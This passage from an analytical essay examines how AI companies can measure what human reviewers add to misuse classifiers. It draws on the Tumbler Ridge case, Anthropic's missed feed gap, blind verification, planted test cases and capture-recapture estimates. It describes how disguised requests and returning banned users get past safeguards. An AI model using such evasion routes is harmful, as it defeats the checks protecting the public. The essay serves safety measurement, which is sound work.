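Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, according to Claims Journal (2026). OpenAI has also said that the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Edelson, a law firm that is suing OpenAI, quotes this threshold in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. The page also describes OpenAI's reason for caution, which was that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived at their homes unannounced.

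The plaintiffs say that investigators recognised the danger and their superiors stopped them from acting on it, while OpenAI says that it applied its rule and concluded that the case did not meet it. In either version, a better classifier would not have helped, because the existing one had already flagged the case. A more perceptive reviewer would probably not have changed the outcome either, since the rule required an imminent risk and the attack was still eight months away.

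A strict referral rule can keep many correctly identified threats from reaching the police. Suppose 100 users are planning violence, the classifier flags 90 of them, and reviewers recognise the danger in 85% of those, or 76.5. If the rule excludes half of these because no attack seems imminent, the police hear about only 38. Training reviewers to recognise every real case they see would raise that to 45. Dropping the exclusion instead would raise it to 76.5.

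Enforcement statistics could easily hide this kind of failure. A count of flags and bans would record the June 2025 case as a success, because the system flagged an account and the company acted on it. The case counts as a failure only if the measure is whether anyone who could prevent an attack learned of the danger. A company that wants to claim credit for human review has to say which measure it is using.

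The argument for a high threshold for referring users to the police is serious. If five in every thousand users banned for violent conversations were planning an attack, referring all thousand would send the police to 995 people who were not. Some would be writing fiction, and some would be in a mental health crisis that a visit from armed officers could make worse. A company could reduce that harm by having specialists choose which cases to refer, but only if it acts on their advice. If the plaintiffs' account is accurate, OpenAI had such specialists and did not follow their advice.

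The ban did little on its own. Van Rootselaar opened another account, and the plaintiffs say she kept using it to talk to ChatGPT. Anthropic's platform operator also returned within days. The police can deal with the person, but a ban only keeps a user out until they open a new account.

### What OpenAI has changed, and the lawsuits

OpenAI's April 2026 policy, published eleven weeks after the shooting, does not require a user to have named a target, a means and a time. The company's efforts to stop banned users from returning address the other failure in the response to Van Rootselaar. In October it also announced that it would automatically end some chats about violence.

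These changes would help more with a user who is vague about her plans than with one whose plans are credible but distant, because the word "imminent" remains. Rijo's report of more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 shows that OpenAI does use the procedure, but without a comparable figure for mid-2025, it does not show whether the company has become more willing to call the police.

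The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI on 9 March. More families sued on 29 April, a week after Altman apologised. Early in September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more suits. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

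The province filed its own suit in California on 21 September, arguing that one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is hard to judge because the police would have had eight months, which is ample time to look into a threat but also long enough for an early visit to lose its effect.

The Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations would be the best evidence of how serious the threat looked in June 2025. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI has refused to give them to the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Until a court or an independent investigator examines them, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI misapplied a reasonable rule or the rule itself was bad.

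### Why these cases say little about frequency

None of these cases came from a random sample. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. It published five biology cases from a period when it banned millions of accounts for all kinds of reasons.

Choosing cases this way can give a badly distorted picture of how companies find misuse. Suppose a company has 100 dangerous users. Classifier flags and routine review catch 80, investigators working without flags catch five, and 15 go undetected, so the company can't report on them. If the company publishes the five most interesting cases, and four of those came from the investigators, a reader might conclude that investigators find 80% of the misuse the company catches, when the true share is about 6%.

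The Tumbler Ridge case became public because people died. OpenAI may have reviewed many similar accounts and declined to refer them without any attack following, but it has not published the number. Its rule looks reckless if there were ten such accounts. The rule is easier to defend if there were ten thousand, and in that case the reviewers in June 2025 faced a much harder task than it seems now.

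Although the eleven-month gap is a single case, it means Anthropic cannot claim that blocking and review fail independently on all of its traffic. To estimate how often they fail together, Anthropic would need to know how much other traffic has bypassed both, and it says there may be gaps it has not found.

Public failures are also a poor way to compare companies, because those that search hardest for failures and disclose the most will appear to have the worst record. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's report about its own safeguards. Even that report is incomplete, because Anthropic redacted one incident in full. Claude, which Anthropic had asked to review the draft, considered that incident among the most informative about how the company's models behave.

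## Measuring how much a human reviewer adds

Published failures show how human review can break down, but not how often it does. To claim that human review reduces risk, a company needs to know five rates: how often reviewers dismiss real misuse that the classifier flagged, how often they confirm harmless cases as misuse, what share of the classifier's misses reaches them by an independent route, how often they recognise the misuse in those cases, and how often the system that sends them cases fails. Ordinary records contain none of these rates because they show what reviewers decided, not whether the decisions were correct.

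The examples below use the reviewer described earlier. A million conversations include 100 dangerous ones. The classifier flags 90 of those and about 1,000 harmless ones. On average, the reviewer dismisses 13.5 of the 90 dangerous conversations and confirms 50 of the 1,000 harmless ones.

### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

The simplest check is to have another person judge the same case without knowing what the first reviewer or the classifier decided. Fingerprint laboratories call this blind verification. The FBI adopted it after a 2004 case in which its laboratory wrongly matched an Oregon lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to a print from a bag of detonators found near the site of the Madrid train bombings. Three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed on the match. Mayfield spent 14 days in custody before the FBI accepted that the print belonged to an Algerian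 man whom the Spanish police had identified.

At the time, an FBI examiner who checked a match knew which colleague had made it. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) did not find enough evidence to blame this procedure for the error, but describes how the FBI changed it. For blind checks, a supervisor now picks an examiner from a different team and gives her one unmarked photograph of the print. She does not see the database screen, which would reveal that the computer had proposed the match. The FBI also sends her some prints that the first examiner excluded or found inconclusive, so she cannot assume that every case is a match. Examiners said they could not guess the original conclusion.

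A company could put a random sample of decided cases back in the queue, disguised as new ones, and have specialists settle any disagreements. This estimates how often reviewers contradict each other, which is only a rough guide to how often they are wrong. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) tested 72 examiners, who wrongly ruled out the true source of a print in 8.8% of comparisons. The researchers estimated that a second examiner working blind would repeat 19% of those errors and contradict the rest. If the two examiners' errors were independent, the second would repeat only 8.8%. Some prints are hard for everyone, so even a perfectly blind check misses some errors that both examiners make.

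Examiners also made six false matches, but no other examiner repeated any of them. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports a similar result from a newer test of 156 examiners, in which other examiners repeated 15% of the wrong exclusions and none of the false matches. Misuse reviewers may still repeat each other's false alarms, since two people trained on the same handbook can misread a rule in the same way.

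If a second reviewer makes some of the same mistakes as the first, the first looks more accurate than she is. Rereading all of the roughly 963 dismissed cases takes a colleague about 80 hours. If she repeats a third of the first reviewer's mistakes, she finds 9 of the 13.5 real cases among them. The company then knows of 85.5 real cases in the queue and calculates that the first reviewer dismissed 10.5% of them, when the true rate is 15%. Rereading one dismissal in ten would take only eight hours, but it would turn up about one real case, which is too few to estimate the rate.

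Hiding the first answer changes what the second person says. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, describe a study of firearms examiners in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner was blind. The study used real casework, where nobody knew the right answers, so it does not show that blind examiners were more accurate. OSAC's *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025), a statement of research needs from an American forensic standards body, warns that blind verification is expensive and that no complete, well-designed, published study has compared its costs and benefits with those of open verification in fingerprint work. A company has a stronger case for using blind review to measure how much reviewers add than for using it as a routine safeguard, because agreement from someone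 who has already seen the first answer is almost worthless as evidence.

### Hiding the verdict at random

A company can measure how much the classifier's verdict sways its reviewers by showing them the verdict in a randomly chosen set of cases and hiding it in the rest. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this with a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who was deciding whether to require cash bail from people who had been arrested. In about half of 1,891 cases, the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. The judge's decisions matched it 5.6 percentage points more often in those cases (standard error 2.0) but were not significantly more accurate.

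Accuracy was hard to measure because nobody could know how a person who got cash bail would have behaved after an unconditional release. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and randomisation solves part of it. The number of people who got cash bail unnecessarily equals the number who would have behaved well after release, minus the number the judge released who did behave well. The number who would have behaved well is unknown, but it is the same on average in both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

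The Wisconsin researchers could see whether released people missed court dates or committed new crimes, but an AI company rarely learns what a user did after it dismissed their case. The company could still randomly hide the classifier's verdict from reviewers to measure how often the verdict changes their decisions, but it needs cases with known answers to find out whether those changes are improvements.

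Reviewers also carry habits from one case to the next. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that this can bias an experiment that randomises case by case. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed had dealt with the problem. These invented rates, for real cases that arrive as outside tips and carry the verdict "not flagged", illustrate it:

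| Reviewer's past cases | Dismisses, verdict hidden | Dismisses, verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict never shown | 15% | 18% |
| Verdict shown in half | 17% | 21% |
| Verdict always shown | 19% | 25% |

A company that randomises case by case sees only the middle row and concludes that the verdict adds 4 percentage points to the dismissal rate. But always showing verdicts adds 10 points compared with never showing them. Three of those points appear the first time a reviewer sees a verdict (Wang and Baiocchi's immediate effect), and the other 7 come from getting used to seeing verdicts (the habituation effect). Reviewers who stop seeing verdicts after relying on them dismiss 19%, which is 4 points worse than those who never saw them (the "skilling effect").

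To separate these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising reviewers instead of cases. Some reviewers always see the verdict, some never do, and others start or stop seeing it at staggered times. This makes the estimate less precise, because a company has far fewer reviewers than cases. The design also assumes that the classifier stays the same throughout the trial and that one reviewer's assignment does not affect another's decisions. The second assumption might fail if reviewers discuss cases with each other.

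When a review queue contains only flagged cases, reviewers know the classifier flagged each one, even if they never see its verdict. To remove that clue, the company has to mix in unflagged cases.

### Planting cases with known answers

Airports already plant cases to test their security officers. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer notices it. The officer gets feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. At many airports, officers whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

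Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied one European airport where officers caught 88% of planted threats on average. Fifty-one officers rated a sample of 600 images containing planted threats and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected into bags. If officers caught every unrealistic threat, their hit rate on the realistic ones would be about 82%.

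Reviewers can just as easily tell that a conversation was planted, for example because the account is new or the user states his plan more neatly than real people do. Plants based on past cases would be more convincing, but they would probably be easier to catch than the cases the company missed.

Easy tests can hide poor performance for years. Scurich and Albright report that error rates on a widely used commercial test for firearms examiners were generally 1% or less, and that the president of the company that sells it had acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier. In a 2023 edition, none of the bullets came from the gun they were compared with. On the three harder bullets, 19% of answers were false matches and almost half were "inconclusive", which the test counted as correct. A misuse reviewer can similarly refer a case to a specialist instead of deciding it. If her evaluation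 counts every referral as correct, she can get a perfect score by referring every case.

Planting misuse cases in the review queue also changes the reviewers' work, because it makes misuse more common and gives them feedback. Both can change how much evidence they require. A miss rate measured while a fifth of the misuse cases are planted may not hold after the planting stops.

Where a planted case enters the process determines which parts it tests. A case that staff add to the review queue tests only the reviewer, while one they type into the chatbot from an ordinary-looking account also tests the classifier, the feed, the order of the queue and the final action. The Houston laboratory in the earlier blind tests planted its 376 prints at the start of the process, which is how it learned that the computer search put the correct print in its top ten only 41.7% of the time, compared with the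 53.4% expected from the quality of the prints, according to CSAFE. Good work by the examiners could not have revealed this. A company that tests its whole process needs somebody who knows about the planted cases and can step in before a reviewer calls the police.

### How many planted cases are enough

A reviewer who catches all 30 planted cases might still miss 10% of real ones. Someone with a 10% miss rate has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of catching all 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for this situation. If something has not happened in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

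| Planted cases, none missed | Miss rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At five minutes each, 300 cases take 25 hours to review, though writing them takes much longer. If ten reviewers judge 30 each without a miss, the team's average miss rate is probably below 1%, but 30 cases can only show that any one reviewer's rate is probably below 10%. These limits assume that the cases are independent. Thirty rewordings of one poisoning plot are closer to a single case, and testing reviewers on 300 crude plots shows little about how they handle disguised ones.

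Upper limits are useful for deciding whether a claim has enough support, but they can mislead when a company uses them in further calculations. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using upper limits this way to be cautious may backfire, and recommend using all the available information instead. For example, a company might compare a human reviewer who missed none of 30 planted cases with an AI reviewer that missed 240 of 3,000. The upper limits on their miss rates are 10% for the person and about 9% for the AI, so comparing only the limits would lead the company to choose the AI. But the AI almost certainly misses about 8%, while the person's most likely miss rate is much lower.

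### Looking at what the classifier let through

Reviewing only flagged cases cannot reveal a classifier's recall, the share of all real cases that it flags. If a queue contains 90 real cases, recall is 90% if the classifier missed 10 others, but 9% if it missed 910, and the queue looks the same either way.

A random sample of unflagged conversations is little help, because only ten of the 999,000 in the example are dangerous. A sample of 10,000 takes 833 hours to read and has a 90% chance of containing none of them. By the rule of three, finding none means the unflagged traffic could still contain up to 300 dangerous conversations, so recall could be from 23% to 100%.

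The company can do better by reading more of the conversations that look risky. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that has done this daily for over a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks a platform's rules. A model's scores help determine each item's chance of selection, and the estimate corrects for that chance. If staff read one in 20 conversations of a given kind, each dangerous one they find among them counts as 20.

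With invented figures for the ten missed cases, a sample of 10,000 might look like this:

| Classifier's score | Conversations | Dangerous | Read | Dangerous cases found, on average | Each counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 9,000 | 6 | 4,500 | 3 | 2 |
| Middling | 90,000 | 3 | 4,500 | 0.15 | 20 |
| Very low | 900,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 900 |

In the same 833 hours, reviewers now find about three dangerous conversations instead of 0.1. Averaged over many audits, the estimate is exactly ten. But in about six out of seven audits, the reviewers find nothing in the lower two groups, and the estimate is about six.

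This method fails when the classifier is confidently wrong. If users had learned to disguise their requests so well that eight of the ten dangerous conversations got very low scores, and the other two groups had one each, 94% of audits would estimate that there were either zero or two dangerous conversations in total. A company can reduce this risk by also sampling on signals that don't depend on the classifier, such as links to banned accounts, and by always reading some conversations with very low scores.

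Manickavasagam's system has a language model label the sample, which makes daily measurement affordable. If that model misses the same disguised misuse as the classifier, the audit will miss it too. The system checks the model against items with trusted labels. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a similar "golden set" that Pinterest's subject experts put together. An AI company's golden set would have to include cases that no classifier found, such as those from outside tips.

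Unfinished reviews are another source of error. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) points out that if violations take longer to verify than harmless items, leaving out items still under review makes violations look too rare. In a misuse audit, these would be the conversations a specialist is still reviewing. The post recommends waiting until few verdicts are missing.

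If reviewers know they are reading an audit sample of unflagged conversations, they will expect to find nothing. Mixing the sample into the normal queue avoids this and lets a company compare how reviewers treat flagged and unflagged cases. But adding 500 unflagged conversations to the 1,090 flagged ones would cut the share of real misuse in the queue from 8.3% to about 5.7%, which might itself change reviewers' standards.

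### Estimating the cases that nobody found

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many cases none of the routes caught. Ecologists use it to count animals, such as the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch more. If a tenth of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many infections go unrecorded, as in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*.

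For misuse, the two catches could be the classifier's flags and outside tips. In the earlier example with crude and disguised cases, the results for 100 dangerous cases are on average:

| | Other route finds | Other route misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier finds | 56.4 | 33.6 | 90 |
| Classifier misses | 3.6 | 6.4 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The company knows about the 93.6 cases that at least one route found. The classifier flagged 56.4 of the 60 cases that the other route found, or 94%, so under this method the company assumes that the classifier flagged 94% of all dangerous cases. Dividing the classifier's 90 flagged cases by 0.94 gives a total of 95.7, so about two cases seem to have escaped both routes, when the actual number is 6.4.

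The estimate is too low because disguised cases are harder for both routes to catch. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists the assumptions behind the two-catch method, including that the catches are independent and that every member of the population is equally likely to be caught. Disease counts also break the second assumption. In *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, a study of whooping cough, the researchers expected milder cases to be less likely to be tested and recorded.

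Other problems push the estimate up by reducing the measured overlap between the two routes. If the company bans users as soon as the classifier flags them, some will never send the threatening letter that would have prompted a tip. The company may also fail to notice that a flagged account and a reported one belong to the same person.

Sorting the cases by difficulty can reduce the error. In the example, the classifier finds 49 of the crude cases, the other route finds 45, and both find 44.1, which gives the correct total of 50. The figures for disguised cases are 41, 15 and 12.3, which again give 50. In practice, difficulty also varies within each group, so some error would remain.

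A third route can reveal whether the first two depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources but found only one study that had used that many. A random sample of all traffic would be an ideal second catch, because chance alone decides what it contains, but it would contain almost no dangerous cases. Without better data, a company that suspects that the same cases are hard for both routes to catch should treat the estimate as a likely minimum and should not report two missed cases as evidence that its safeguards are nearly complete.

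### The burden on users and reviewers

An audit of 10,000 unflagged conversations also exposes the private chats of thousands of people, nearly all of them innocent. Sampling by score reduces this intrusion, since reviewers in the example read about 3,200 conversations for every dangerous one they find, instead of 100,000. The intrusion is easier to defend when reviewers are looking for planned killings or biological weapons than when they are looking for spam.

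Each way of protecting privacy also hides some misuse. A company could sample only users who have agreed to let it use their data, but people planning a crime may be less likely to agree. It could remove names, but sometimes a threat looks serious only because it contains a real name. It could have a model read the sample first so that people see far fewer conversations, but the model might discard the misuse that the classifier missed.

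The workload is more manageable for large companies because the sample does not need to grow with the traffic. Its precision depends mainly on how many conversations reviewers read and how common misuse is. Reading 10,000 unflagged conversations takes about nine times as long as reviewing the flags from a million conversations, but under 1% as long as reviewing the flags from a billion.

Reviewers also have to read disturbing material, and blind second review exposes two people to it instead of one. Planted cases add descriptions of violence that nobody would otherwise have read. Companies can limit the harm by capping the number of distressing cases per shift, letting reviewers opt out of some subjects, and testing with text when images are not essential. They should not plant child sexual abuse images. Knowing that a disturbing case may be a test might make the job easier to bear, but it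 might also lead reviewers to take real cases less seriously.

### Assigning credit

A company can combine these methods to decide how much credit its human channel deserves:

1. Define the outcome, such as blocking an answer, banning a user or warning the police, and decide what the system would do without reviewers.
2. Test the feed. Send a harmless test message that the classifier is certain to flag through every product and contractor platform each day, and check that it reaches the queue. Such a test could have exposed Anthropic's eleven-month gap within a day. Give no credit on channels without a test.
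3. Plant known cases among the flags to estimate how often reviewers dismiss real misuse, and use blind second review to look for kinds of mistake that the plants do not cover.
4. Audit unflagged traffic to estimate how many cases the classifier misses, and count how many of those reach reviewers by an independent route.
5. Plant realistic tips about unflagged cases to find out how often reviewers recognise them, with the classifier's verdict on the screen if reviewers normally see it.
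6. Have specialists recheck a random sample of confirmed cases, without seeing the earlier decisions, to estimate how many harmless users the company punishes.
7. Repeat the measurements after any major change to the classifier, the threshold, the reviewers' screen or their workload.

The results for misses fit into one formula. Let *f* be the share of dangerous cases that arrive while the feed is broken, *m* the classifier's miss rate and *d* the rate at which reviewers dismiss real flagged cases. Let *r* be the share of the classifier's misses that reach reviewers by another route, and *c* the share of those that they confirm. If a broken feed also stops tips, then

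total miss rate = *f* + (1 − *f*) × [*m*(1 − *rc*) + (1 − *m*)*d*]

The earlier example had *m* = 10%, *r* = 36%, *c* = 80% and *d* = 14.1%. If the feed fails for 2% of dangerous cases, the total miss rate is 21.4%. Using capture-recapture to estimate *r* would have produced 63% instead of 36% and greatly overstated the value of tips.

Whether 21.4% is an improvement depends on the alternative. A company without reviewers might keep the same threshold, or it might raise the threshold until the classifier punished no more harmless users than the reviewers do now. Suppose the classifier would then miss 40 of the 100 dangerous cases:

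| | Dangerous cases missed | Harmless users punished |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, same threshold | 10 | about 1,000 |
| Classifier alone, higher threshold | 40 | about 50 |
| Classifier and reviewers | 21.4 | about 50 |

Compared with using the classifier alone at the same threshold, adding reviewers reduces only false alarms. But if the company would have raised the threshold without reviewers, adding them cuts misses by almost half.

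Reviewers deserve separate, and much smaller, credit for catching what the classifier misses. They recover about 2.8 of its ten misses, which reduces the misses by a factor of 1.4. Even that estimate is uncertain. If the company based the 80% confirmation rate on 30 planted tips, of which reviewers dismissed six, the true dismissal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%, which would put the number of recovered cases between about 2.2 and 3.3.
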